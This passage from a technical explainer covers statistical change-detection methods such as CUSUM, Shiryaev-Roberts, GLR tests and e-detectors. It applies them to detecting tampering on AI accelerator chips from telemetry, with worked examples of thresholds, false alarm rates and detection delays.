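Suppose the verifier removes the lower boundary so that the test never clears the chip. The sum then keeps falling while the readings are clean, so the longer the owner waits before tampering, the longer detection tends to take. After a year of clean daily readings at δ = 0.5, the sum is about 365 × −0.125 = −46. If the owner then tampers with the chip, the sum rises by 0.125 a day on average, taking about a year to return to zero and another 37 days to reach the alarm threshold of 4.60. If the owner waits two years, the sum will have fallen to about −91, and a chip with a three-year working life will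 probably be retired before the alarm.

Restarting the SPRT from zero each time it clears the chip limits the delay in detecting later tampering, because the sum can never fall much below −4.60. But if tampering begins when the sum is −4, the sum must first climb back to zero, which takes an extra 32 days on average. The readings from before the change cause this delay, even though they are evidence only about a period that no longer concerns the verifier.

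### Page's reset

The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954. One way to derive it is to ask how much evidence the verifier would have if it knew when the change happened.

Let L(t) be the sum of the log-likelihood ratios up to reading t. If tampering began just after reading j, only the later readings bear on it, and their combined evidence is L(t) − L(j). The verifier doesn't know j, so it tries every possible value and keeps the one that gives the most evidence. This is the j where L(j) is lowest, so the result is the current sum minus its lowest value so far.

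This height is easy to update. A new reading adds its log-likelihood ratio, and if that takes the sum to a new low, the height is zero. Writing W for the height gives

W(t) = max[0, W(t − 1) + δ × x(t) − δ²/2].

Dividing everything by δ gives the usual form of CUSUM:

S(t) = max[0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k], with k = δ/2.

The monitor starts at S(0) = 0 and raises an alarm when S reaches the threshold h. The allowance k is the midpoint between the clean and the tampered mean, so on average S loses δ/2 per reading before the change and gains δ/2 per reading after it. The reset to zero discards evidence that the chip has been clean so far, which has no bearing on whether someone will tamper with it later.

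Bartroff and Tartakovsky also describe CUSUM as equivalent to starting a new SPRT at every reading, each with an upper boundary but no lower one, and raising an alarm as soon as any of them reaches that boundary. CUSUM does this while storing only one number, and the verifier doesn't have to choose a day on which to start averaging.

Wald's error probabilities no longer apply to the CUSUM because it searches over all starting points. This search makes a high value more likely to occur by chance, and a CUSUM that runs long enough will certainly raise a false alarm. With δ = 0.5 and an upper boundary of 4.60 for W, false alarms occur about every 1,400 readings on average. The designer therefore controls the average run length, the mean number of readings before an alarm when nothing has changed, instead of a single false alarm probability.

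### A worked example

The following ten residuals are invented. The chip is clean for the first four readings, and then tampering raises the mean by one standard deviation, so δ = 1 and k = 0.5. The threshold is h = 4.

| Reading | Residual x | x − k | Sum without reset | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | −1.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −2.3 | 0 |
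| 5 (tampering begins) | 1.4 | 0.9 | −1.4 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −1.3 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 4.7 (alarm) |

At reading 3, CUSUM rises to 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. At reading 4 it would fall to 0.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.5, so it resets to zero. It then rises, apart from one small drop, and crosses the threshold at the sixth tampered reading. The largest residual is 2.1, so an alarm set to trigger on single readings above three standard deviations would not have gone off. The sum without a reset had fallen by 2.3 before the tampering began, so by reading 10 it has reached only 2.4, which is 2.3 lower than CUSUM.

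The last zero of the CUSUM statistic before an alarm is also an estimate of when the change happened. Here it is at reading 4, which is correct, but in practice the estimate can easily be off by several readings. An investigator can compare the estimated date with maintenance logs and camera footage.

This CUSUM detects only upward shifts, but tampering could also lower a measurement. To catch both, the verifier runs a second CUSUM with the sign of the residuals reversed, which also produces more chance alarms. The threshold of 4 is much too low for real use. At that threshold, the upward CUSUM alone would raise a chance alarm about every 340 readings, or about 30 a day in a fleet of 10,000 chips that each report once a day.

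### What it means for CUSUM to be optimal

Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, note that Page wanted a scheme that was easy to use and performed well, rather than one that was provably the best. Proving that CUSUM is the best required a precise definition of detection delay. A single simulated run does not establish the average delay. Xie and colleagues illustrate CUSUM with a run in which the mean shifts by 0.1 at reading 500. A threshold of 2 on the log-likelihood scale detects the shift 60 readings later, while a threshold of 1 would have caused a false alarm at reading 112. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, calculated exact averages and found a mean delay of more than 200 readings for almost the same threshold, so the delay in the simulated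 run was much shorter than average.

Even the mean delay depends on when the change happens and on the readings that came before it. Bartroff and Tartakovsky point out that no rule with a given average run length is fastest for every possible time of change. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, got around this by judging each rule by its worst case. His criterion has two parts:

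- On a clean chip, the average run length must be at least some chosen number γ.
- Among the rules that satisfy this, the best is the one with the smallest worst-case delay. To find a rule's worst-case delay, take the mean delay for every possible time of change and every possible history of readings before it, and keep the largest.

*Optimality of Non-Restarting CUSUM charts* (2012) describes this worst case as the longest average delay that any sequence of readings before the change can produce. Without a reset, the sum can fall arbitrarily far before the change, so the worst-case delay has no bound. CUSUM's delay is longest when the earlier readings leave the sum at zero, because a higher sum is already closer to the alarm threshold. The sum also starts at zero, so the worst-case delay equals the mean delay when tampering begins at the first reading, which is easy to simulate.

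Lorden proved that for large γ no rule can have a worst-case delay much below

ln(γ) / (δ²/2),

and that CUSUM achieves this. In *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, 1986), the result became exact: for every γ, not just in the limit, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay of any rule, provided its threshold makes the average run length equal to γ.

In Lorden's formula, delay grows with the logarithm of the average run length γ, so false alarms can be made much rarer with a relatively small increase in delay. For δ = 0.5, making them ten times rarer should add ln(10) / 0.125, or about 18 readings. Exact calculations by Moustakides and colleagues agree, with the worst-case delay rising from 30.6 to 48.6 readings as the average run length increases from 1,000 to 10,000. The formula is much less accurate for the delay itself. At γ = 10,000 it gives 74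 readings, about 50% more than the exact figure, so it is useful for understanding the trade-off, but choosing the threshold requires proper run-length formulas.

Lorden's criterion assumes the worst possible readings before the change. This can seem too pessimistic for an accidental fault such as a fan failure, which isn't timed to evade detection, and a less strict criterion by Moshe Pollak averages over those readings instead. But a chip's owner who can see the telemetry might wait to start tampering until just after the sum has reset, and Lorden's criterion is reasonable for that case. *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), a later paper by Moustakides, shows that the criterion arises naturally if the time of the change may depend on the readings so far and the verifier knows nothing about that dependence.

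The same paper suggests that detection could be faster than with CUSUM if the change can happen only at certain known times. This might apply to a chip whose enclosure is opened only for scheduled maintenance, if cameras cover it between visits. The verifier would then need to consider only the maintenance dates as possible starting points, so a high value would be less likely to occur by chance.

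### What the theorems assume

Lorden's and Moustakides's results, in the form given here, assume independent readings, a sudden change that lasts, and exact knowledge of the distributions before and after it. Tamper telemetry will probably violate all these assumptions to some extent.

The most obvious mismatch is between the size of the shift a CUSUM is designed for and the size of the actual shift. A CUSUM designed for δ = 0.5 with an average run length of 10,000 takes about 18 readings to raise an alarm if the actual shift is 1, slightly more than the 15 that a CUSUM designed for that shift would take. If the actual shift is 0.1, it takes about 1,500 readings instead of 605. A shift of 0.1 is smaller than the allowance of 0.25, so the sum still tends to fall after the tampering, and the alarm comes only when chance pushes the sum over the threshold.

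It is therefore safer to design for a shift that is too small than for one that is too large. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) shows that if the verifier knows only that the distributions before and after the change belong to certain classes, then under some conditions the best worst-case rule is a CUSUM designed for the pair that is hardest to tell apart. If the shift is known only to be at least 0.3, for example, this means designing for 0.3. The resulting CUSUM detects larger shifts more slowly than one designed for them, but larger shifts are quick to detect anyway.

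Errors in the clean distribution are more dangerous because they affect false alarms. If the baseline is wrong by more than k, a clean chip's residuals will drive the sum steadily upward to an alarm, just as an innocent change can. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) makes the related point that the optimality theorems concern the exact log-likelihood ratio. The paper claims no optimality for its own rules, which approximate the ratio, but it calculates how much delay the approximation adds.

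Dependence between readings is less of an obstacle. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that compares how probable each reading is given all the earlier ones, and this version is still optimal in the limit of rare false alarms. For the simple autocorrelation model with a known φ, it is the same as running CUSUM on the corrected residuals, except for the larger jump at the first tampered reading. No comparable theorem covers slow drift whose course is unknown, or tampering that comes and goes.

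### Alternatives to CUSUM

Walter Shewhart introduced control charts for factories in the 1920s and 1930s, and the single-reading rule is the simplest of them. It is weak on small shifts, but Xie and colleagues note that it maximises the chance of detecting a change at the first reading after it happens. This makes it the better choice for large shifts. It catches a shift of five standard deviations in about two readings, while a CUSUM designed for δ = 1 with equally rare chance alarms needs three or four. A verifier can run both with little extra work.

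An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, also uses past readings but gradually discounts them. Its update rule is

Z(t) = λ × x(t) + (1 − λ) × Z(t − 1),

where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.1, a reading from ten steps ago has about 35% of the weight of the newest one. The verifier does not have to specify δ, although a small λ works best for small shifts and a large λ for large ones. The average is also easy to interpret, since it estimates the current mean of the residuals, and for that reason it makes a good display for the people who look after the chips. Its weakness is that it has no reset. If Z happens to stand at −0.5 when tampering begins, it first has to make up that ground, and an owner who can see the readings could wait for such a moment.

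The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is CUSUM's closest rival. CUSUM keeps only the starting point that gives the most evidence, while Shiryaev–Roberts adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points. It too needs only one stored number:

R(t) = [1 + R(t − 1)] × exp[δ × x(t) − δ²/2].

It is optimal for tampering that happens long after monitoring began, when the verifier has already investigated several false alarms and restarted the procedure each time. Moustakides and colleagues compared the two rules at an average run length of 10,000 readings. All delays are mean numbers of readings:

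| Shift δ | Worst case: CUSUM | Worst case: Shiryaev–Roberts | Distant change: CUSUM | Distant change: Shiryaev–Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,637 | 7,227 | 4,713 | 3,961 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 684 | 531 | 516 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 52.3 | 45.5 | 44.9 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 15.7 | 14.3 | 14.2 |

The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts makes a large difference only at δ = 0.01, where either rule would need more than ten years of daily readings. For shifts that a monitor could realistically detect within a chip's working life, Shiryaev–Roberts is at most 3% faster on distant changes and 6% to 13% slower in the worst case. CUSUM therefore seems the better default against an owner who can choose when to tamper, and Shiryaev–Roberts is a reasonable choice if the owner cannot see the readings. Shiryaev's original procedure calculates the probability that a change has already happened, but it requires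 a credible estimate of how often owners tamper, and none exists for AI chips.

A generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLR test, is useful when the verifier has little idea how large the shift will be. It searches over the size of the shift as well as the starting point. For normally distributed residuals, the best-fitting shift is just the average since the supposed start, and the evidence from the last m readings is

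(sum of the last m residuals)² / 2m.

The monitor calculates this for every m and compares the largest value with its threshold. In the worked example, the last six residuals add up to 7.7, which gives 7.7² / 12 = 4.9, slightly more than the 4.7 from CUSUM with δ = 1. Because the GLR test estimates δ from the data, it also fits random noise more closely and needs a higher threshold for the same average run length. Lorden's 1971 paper showed that, despite this higher threshold, the test's delay approaches the best possible for every shift size in its range as false alarms become rarer.

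According to Xie and colleagues, the main drawback of the GLR test is that it generally has no simple update rule, so the monitor has to keep old readings and search them again each time a new one arrives. A common solution is to search only a recent window, but the window must be long if weak evidence is to accumulate slowly. The full search is trivial for chips that report once a day, because three years of data contain only about 1,100 possible starting points for a change, but it would be considerable at ten readings a second. In that case the verifier can run several CUSUMs at once, for example ones designed for shifts of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and raise an alarm when any of them crosses its threshold. This covers most of the range that a GLR test would and requires storing only three numbers per chip for each direction of shift.

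## Setting the alarm threshold and its cost in delay

The average run length of a CUSUM is the mean number of readings before it raises a false alarm. Xie and colleagues note that if the verifier restarts the test after every false alarm, the false alarm rate is the reciprocal of the average run length. An average run length of 1,000 therefore means one false alarm per 1,000 readings in the long run.

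A CUSUM designed to detect a shift of size δ has an allowance of k = δ/2. With k fixed, the threshold h determines both the average run length and the delay.

### Siegmund's formula

Software can calculate run lengths numerically, but an approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985 is accurate enough for most purposes and easier to reason with. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, use it for its simplicity. Let Δ be the true mean of the residuals minus k, which is the average change in the sum per reading, and let b = h + 1.166. The mean number of readings before an alarm is then

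N = [exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²),

or b² if Δ is exactly zero. The 1.166 corrects for overshoot, which also affected the length of the SPRT.

On a clean chip Δ = −k, and the formula gives the average run length:

N = [exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1] / (2k²).

On a tampered chip, Δ = δ/2, so the exponential term is close to zero and N is approximately b/Δ − 1/(2Δ²). The first term is the time the sum takes to climb to b at an average of Δ per reading. The second is a small reduction, because the reset stops the sum from falling below zero in the first few readings. Raising the threshold therefore increases the delay linearly, but increases the average run length on an untampered chip exponentially.

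For k = 0.5 and h = 5, the formula gives about 940 readings between false alarms and a delay of 10.3 readings in detecting a shift of one standard deviation. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, calculates the same case numerically and gives a delay of 10.4. For a pair of CUSUMs, one for upward shifts and one for downward, it gives an average of 465 readings between false alarms, which is about 931 for each CUSUM alone. The formula is also within 2% of the exact delays that Moustakides and colleagues calculated for shifts between 0.1 and 1.

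For such a pair, the false alarm rates add up: 1/N = 1/N(up) + 1/N(down). The examples below use a single upward CUSUM.

### A fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose a verifier monitors 100,000 chips, each of which delivers one independent residual a day, and can tolerate one chance alarm a month across the fleet. The fleet produces 3 million residuals in 30 days, so the average run length must be 3 million residuals, or about 8,200 years for a single chip. No chip will run that long, but the figure shows how rare a chance alarm on any one chip must be.

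For δ = 1 and k = 0.5, the formula gives b as about ln(1,500,000) = 14.2, so h is about 13.1. The average delay is (14.2 − 1) / 0.5, or about 26 days, with a standard deviation of roughly 10 days. The single-reading rule with a threshold of 4.97 has the same average run length but takes 76 years to detect the same shift.

A shift of 0.25, such as the one from the 2-watt device in the power example, is much harder to detect. With k = 0.125, the threshold rises to about 44.6 and the average delay to 334 days, with a standard deviation of about 135 days. An owner who installed such a device on the first day could typically use it for almost a third of the chip's three-year life before the alarm.

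| Shift δ | Allowance k | Threshold h (one alarm a month) | Delay in days (one alarm a month) | Delay in days (one alarm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 13.1 | 26 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 24.5 | 95 | 115 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 44.6 | 334 | 414 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 95.0 | 1,723 | 2,220 |

Because of the logarithm in Lorden's formula, making chance alarms twelve times rarer adds only about 5 days of delay at δ = 1 and 80 days at δ = 0.25. Delay also grows logarithmically with fleet size, so a verifier with a million chips who still wants only one alarm a month would wait 4.6 days longer at δ = 1. Watching for downward shifts as well adds 1.4 days at δ = 1 and 22 days at δ = 0.25, since each of the two CUSUMs then needs an average run length of 6 million.

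The size of the shift matters far more, because delay grows roughly with 1/δ². In this example, dividing δ by four multiplies the delay by 12.6 rather than 16, because a CUSUM tuned to a small shift moves slowly and has fewer separate chances to cross its threshold at random, so a slightly lower threshold gives the same false-alarm rate.

Improving the residuals is therefore usually a better way to shorten the delay than adjusting the threshold. If a better baseline halved the scatter of the power readings from 8 watts to 4, the 2-watt device would produce a shift of 0.5, and the delay would fall from 334 days to 95. To reach 95 days by lowering the threshold instead, the verifier would have to accept about 2,000 chance alarms a month.

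Taking readings more often also shortens the delay, if the readings are independent. With ten a day, the average run length has to be 30 million readings, and detecting a shift of 1 takes 31 readings, or about three days. At one reading a day, any shift below about 0.13 takes more than three years to detect on average. To catch a shift that small, the verifier needs a better signal, more frequent readings or evidence from other chips.

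One alarm a month is an arbitrary choice. Factories often derive the threshold from costs instead. The model that Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay use includes the cost of each sample, of searching for a fault that doesn't exist, and of each hour that a real fault goes unnoticed. They minimise the total cost and the detection delay together, which gives a manager a range of designs to choose from. A verifier could estimate the cost of inspecting a chip, but would have to guess two of the model's other inputs, how often tampering occurs and what it costs per hour while undetected. It seems more practical to start from the number of false alarms that the inspectors can handle.

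### When the baseline is slightly wrong

These calculations assume that a clean chip's residuals have a mean of exactly 0 and a standard deviation of exactly 1. SigmaXL, a statistics add-in for Excel, bases its run lengths on the same assumption, and its help page warns that the assumption will probably not hold in practice.

Suppose the baseline's predictions are too low by 0.1 standard deviations (0.8 watts in the power example), an error too small to notice on a graph. Clean residuals then average 0.1, and the CUSUM designed for δ = 1 loses 0.4 per reading on average instead of 0.5. Its average run length drops from 3 million readings to about 273,000, so false alarms rise from one a month to eleven.

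The error affects the CUSUM designed for δ = 0.25 far more, because it offsets most of that CUSUM's allowance, which is only 0.125. The average run length falls to about 5,300, and the fleet produces around 570 false alarms a month.

Errors in the other direction don't offset this. If the predictions are 0.1 too high, false alarms at δ = 1 become about twelve times rarer and the delay rises to 32 days. If the predictions are too low for half the chips and too high for the other half, the fleet would still have five or six times as many false alarms as planned.

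A baseline mean estimated from n independent readings has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, so 100 daily readings per chip leave a typical error of 0.1. Averaged over the spread of these errors, the fleet would have about 13 times the intended number of false alarms at δ = 1, and the worst 4% of chips would produce roughly two thirds of them. With 400 readings per chip, the fleet would still have about double the intended number. False alarms also become about nine times as frequent if the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the baseline value.

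Statisticians often assume that the distribution before the change is known. Wang and Xie (2022) do so in their tutorial, *Sequential change-point detection*, because there is usually plenty of data from that period. But a chip may offer only a few weeks of trustworthy data before the manufacturer hands it over. Wang and Xie add that when the pre-change distribution is uncertain, false alarms are harder to control and the procedures generally need more computation.

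A simple way to protect against baseline error is to add a margin to the allowance. If the verifier is confident that the error is at most 0.1, it can design the CUSUM to distinguish a mean of 0.1 from a mean of δ. False alarms then stay within the limit for any error up to 0.1. On a chip whose baseline is correct, the margin raises the delay from 26 to 32 days at δ = 1, which is tolerable, but from 334 to 838 days at δ = 0.25. For weak signals, the accuracy of the baseline can therefore matter more than the choice of threshold.

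### Why a long average can hide early false alarms

Very different patterns of alarms can have the same average run length. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives the example of a rule that tosses a coin at the first reading, then raises an alarm immediately on heads or at reading 7 on tails. Its average run length is 4, but half of all alarms come at the first reading. Ramdas credits Yajun Mei with emphasising in 2008 that a rule with a long average run length can still have a substantial risk of early false alarms.

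The average time to a false alarm in the fleet example is 3 million days, or thousands of years, but the verifier will see only the first three years, so only early false alarms matter for chips. An ordinary CUSUM that starts at zero causes no trouble here, because its false alarms arrive at a nearly constant rate. About 0.04% of clean chips would raise one within three years, or 36 in the whole fleet.

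*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a common refinement of CUSUM called the head start, in which the sum begins at h/2 instead of zero so that it reacts faster to a problem that is already present. For h = 5, this shortens the delay in detecting a shift of 1 from 10.4 readings to 6.4 and reduces the average run length before a false alarm only from 465 to 430.

In the fleet example, a head start at δ = 1 would start each chip's sum at about 6.5. A clean chip's sum would then have about a 0.08% chance of reaching 13.1 before first falling back to zero. This barely changes the average run length, but across 100,000 chips it would produce about 80 false alarms, nearly all in the first few weeks, a period for which the verifier had planned for one or two. A head start is better suited to a single chip that has just gone back into service after an investigation.

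Ramdas works out a more extreme version of the same trade-off. A rule with an average run length of 100 uses a loose limit for the first reading, with a 10% false alarm probability, and a strict limit afterward. If the mean has already shifted by 1 when monitoring starts, the probability of detecting the shift at the first reading is 39%, compared with 9% for a rule with a constant limit. However, the worst-case delay rises from 10.8 readings to 11.5, and a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce 10,000 false alarms on the first day.

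Averaging run lengths over unequal chips can also hide false alarms. Suppose 99% of the chips have an average run length of 10 million, and 1% have poor baselines and an average run length of 1,000. The fleet's mean is 9.9 million, more than three times what the verifier asked for, but the 1,000 poor chips raise about 30 false alarms a month. A single broken sensor that always reports a residual of zero never raises an alarm, so it makes the fleet's mean infinite. The verifier should therefore average the chips' false alarm rates instead of their run lengths.

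The verifier can also limit the probability of a false alarm instead of the average run length. *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), a reply to Mei's article, proposes limiting this probability locally in time and applies the method to a normal mean with an unknown baseline. Bock's *Consequences of using the probability of a false alarm as the false alarm measure* (2007) compares fixing the average run length with fixing the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A CUSUM with a constant threshold cannot meet the second requirement if it runs indefinitely, but because a chip has a limited working life, the verifier can limit the probability over a fixed period. For a 95% probability of no false alarm anywhere in the fleet for three years, the verifier needs an average run length of about 2.2 billion readings. The detection delay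 is then 40 days at δ = 1 and 545 days at δ = 0.25.

### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, introduced a class of monitoring statistics with stronger guarantees on false alarms. An e-detector is a running statistic M that is never negative. On clean data, its average value when monitoring stops is at most the average number of readings taken, whatever rule is used to decide when to stop. If the verifier raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold b (here not Siegmund's h + 1.166), the average run length is at least b. Ramdas shows that the probability of a false alarm within the first t readings is also at most t/b.

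To prove the second guarantee, suppose we stop at reading t or when M first reaches b, whichever comes first. The average of M when we stop is at most t. Since M is at least b whenever there was an alarm, b times the probability of an alarm by reading t cannot exceed t.

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic is an e-detector if the clean distribution is known, because its average on clean data rises by exactly 1 per reading. CUSUM, written as a likelihood ratio instead of a logarithm, never exceeds the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, so the same guarantee applies to it. With b = 3 million, the expected number of false alarms across the fleet is at most one in the first 30 days and at most about 36 in three years. Neither a head start nor the coin-tossing rule could satisfy such a limit.

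The guarantee increases the delay because it doesn't use the exact shape of the distribution. For δ = 1, CUSUM needs a threshold of h = ln(3,000,000) = 14.9 instead of 13.1, and the delay rises from 26 days to 30. For δ = 0.25, it rises from 334 days to 455.

E-detectors are more useful when the verifier does not know the clean distribution exactly. Shin and colleagues build them for whole classes of distributions, such as all those with a mean below some limit and values within a fixed range. They demonstrate the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' points difference in each basketball game from 2010 to 2018. They assume only that a weak team's average difference is −1 or lower and that no game ends with a difference above 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, which guarantees an average run length of more than ten regular seasons, the e-detector signals an improvement in the 2014–15 season,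 after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

A verifier could treat telemetry similarly and assume that a clean chip's mean residual is at most 0.1, with scatter no wider than that of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The margin described earlier does this for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues don't require independent or identically distributed readings, but the limit on the mean has to hold for each reading given the earlier ones. Strong autocorrelation can violate that limit, because after one high reading the next is likely to be high too. The verifier therefore still has to remove the correlation first.

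The bound on false alarms also holds regardless of when or why tampering begins. Shin and colleagues allow for an adversary who watches the readings and chooses when to start. Their results on detection delay are narrower because they typically require the readings after the change to be independent of those before it. An owner who adapts the tampering to the telemetry could violate that condition.

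Ramdas extends the guarantee to monitoring periods whose length depends on the data. If the verifier retires or replaces chips partly because of their readings, the probability of a false alarm before retirement is at most the average time to retirement divided by b. The bound can also be stated in terms of the number of readings taken instead of the days elapsed, which suits chips that are often switched off. Ramdas also proves the converse, that any alarm rule satisfying the bound for every such period is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. A verifier who wants this protection therefore need only consider e-detectors.

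### When the shift differs from the design

The verifier must choose k without knowing how far tampering will move the mean. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, show that a wrong guess does not weaken the guarantee on false alarms. If the threshold on the log-likelihood scale is ln(A), the average run length is at least A for any assumed shift, because false alarms depend only on clean data.

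A wrong guess does affect the delay. According to Wu and Yang, it reduces the average gain in evidence per reading by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true tampered distribution and the assumed one. For normal residuals with a true shift δ and an assumed shift d, the average gain per reading becomes

δ²/2 − (δ − d)²/2 = d × (δ − d/2).

If the verifier assumes a shift of 1 and the true shift is 0.75, the gain is 0.25 instead of 0.28, which hardly matters. At a true shift of 0.5 or less there is no gain, and Wu and Yang's bound on the delay no longer applies.

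Siegmund's formula still works there. The table gives the average delay in days for the fleet example, with one false alarm a month in every column. In the last column, the verifier runs all three CUSUMs at once and makes each a third as likely to raise a false alarm.

| True shift | Designed for 1 | Designed for 0.5 | Designed for 0.25 | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 24 | at most 10 |
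| 1 | 26 | 33 | 52 | at most 29 |
| 0.5 | 202 | 95 | 119 | at most 104 |
| 0.25 | about 9,700 | 659 | 334 | at most 370 |

The CUSUM designed for a shift of 1 needs about 27 years to detect a shift of 0.25. The one designed for 0.25 detects a shift of 1 in 52 days, which is twice the optimal delay but may still be acceptable. Running all three CUSUMs makes the delay only about 10% longer than if the shift were known in advance. The increase is slightly larger for shifts between the design values. For a shift of 0.35, the delay is at most 213 days, compared with 182 for a CUSUM designed for that shift.

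The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. The verifier can therefore build one for each plausible shift, average them, and keep the same threshold b, without working out how the statistics depend on each other.

Another approach is to estimate the shift while monitoring. Wang and Xie describe adaptive CUSUMs, which insert a running estimate of the new mean into the usual update. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (Xie, Moustakides and Xie, 2022) estimates the mean from the most recent w readings and applies the estimate to the next one. The paper proves that the delay approaches the best possible as false alarms become rarer, provided the window grows, but more slowly than the logarithm of the average run length γ. The window-limited GLR test needs a longer window, at least as long as the detection delay, and so requires much more computation.

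That theory gives little help in choosing the window for weak shifts. An estimate based on w independent readings has a variance of 1/w, and this error reduces the average gain per reading on a tampered chip from δ²/2 to δ²/2 − 1/(2w). For δ = 0.25, the gain is positive only if the window exceeds 16 readings, and the loss falls to 10% only at 160 readings. In the fleet example, ln(γ) is only about 15, so a window shorter than that would not detect this shift reliably. Xie, Moustakides and Xie also propose running several windows in parallel so that the user doesn't have to choose one. But at one reading a day, three ordinary CUSUMs already come within about 10% of the best possible delay for the shifts they are designed for, which leaves an adaptive method little room for improvement.

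## Combining several weak signals

With only one daily residual, the fleet monitor needs 334 days to detect a shift of 0.25. But tampering would probably disturb more than one measurement. A device spliced into a link draws power, adds delay and may cause transmission errors. Even if each effect is too weak to act on alone, together they could be convincing evidence.

### Adding the evidence

Each stream of residuals or counts from a chip is a channel. If the channels fluctuate independently, the probability of a particular set of readings is the product of their separate probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the verifier can add the channels' log-likelihood ratios and run a single CUSUM on the total, even if the channels are of different types. With the weights from the earlier examples, a power residual of 1.5 contributes 0.625, a day without memory errors −0.04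 and a passed attestation −0.009, so the day's total is 0.576.

On a tampered chip, the total for normally distributed residuals averages half the sum of the squared shifts. Several channels therefore act like one channel with a combined shift D, where

D² = δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₘ².

Ten channels that each shift by 0.25 have a combined shift of 0.79. At one false alarm a month across 100,000 chips, Siegmund's formula gives a detection delay of about 41 days for the combined signal, compared with 334 days for a single channel.

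### What correlation takes away

Channels on the same chip are rarely independent. A burst of work raises power, temperature and response times together, and any part of the increase that the baseline fails to predict appears in all three residuals. Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006) warn in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* that monitoring related variables independently can be very misleading.

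The effect is easy to calculate if all m channels have the same shift δ and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The sum of the residuals then shifts by mδ. Its variance is m from the individual channels plus m(m − 1)ρ from the pairs. Dividing the squared shift by the variance gives

D² = mδ² / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

As m grows, D² approaches δ²/ρ and no further channel can raise it above that value. Averaging removes the noise that is peculiar to each channel but leaves the noise that they share. The table gives the average delay in days for δ = 0.25, again with one false alarm a month:

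| Channels | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 334 | 334 |
| 3 | 123 | 146 | 189 |
| 10 | 41 | 74 | 135 |
| 30 | 15 | 52 | 120 |
| No limit | approaches 0 | 41 | 112 |

With ρ = 0.3, going from one channel to three saves 145 days, while going from ten to thirty saves only 15. A baseline that removes some of the shared noise would help more than those twenty extra channels. These correlations are assumptions, as there appear to be no published measurements of how strongly such residuals correlate on an accelerator.

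Ignoring the correlation between channels does much more harm than the correlation itself. If the verifier sets the threshold for ten independent channels and the true correlation ρ is 0.3, the sum's standard deviation is almost twice what the verifier expects, and the fleet produces about 180 false alarms a day. Even assuming ρ = 0.3 when the true value is 0.35 makes false alarms more than three times as frequent.

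### Shifts that stand out against shared noise

The formula assumes the same shift in every channel, which is hard to see because shared noise also moves all the channels together. Other patterns can be much easier to detect. In general,

D² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

where δ is now the list of shifts and Σ the table of variances and correlations, known as the covariance matrix. Bersimis and colleagues give this quantity for charts that look at single sets of readings, and it also determines the average evidence per reading in a CUSUM. For two channels it becomes

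D² = (δ₁² − 2ρδ₁δ₂ + δ₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose one meter measures the power entering the board and another the power entering the chip. Both follow the workload closely, so their residuals might have a correlation of 0.9. A foreign device on the board raises only the board's reading, by 0.25. The chip's meter shows how much of the board's fluctuation is due to the workload, so D² is 0.33 and detection takes about 74 days. If tampering raised both readings by 0.25, detection would take 319 days, only slightly less than with a single meter. *Effect of Measurement Errors on the Multivariate CUSUM CoDa Control Chart* (2022) cites a related finding by Linna and Woodall that charts for several variables can be effective for a shift in one direction and ineffective in another.

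To use these patterns, the verifier replaces the simple sum with a weighted one, with weights Σ⁻¹δ. An equivalent method is whitening, which converts correlated residuals into independent ones before adding up their evidence. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, point out that this requires an accurate covariance matrix from before the change. *Standard Condition Number-Based Robust Signal Detection with Whitening under Uncertainty* (2024) considers radio sensors whose noise is correlated through shared hardware or outside interference. The sensors estimate the covariance while the transmitter is silent, but the noise may be stronger when the sensors are later in use. Chips could have the same problem if the reference period covers only some of the workloads they will later run.

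### Not knowing which channels will shift

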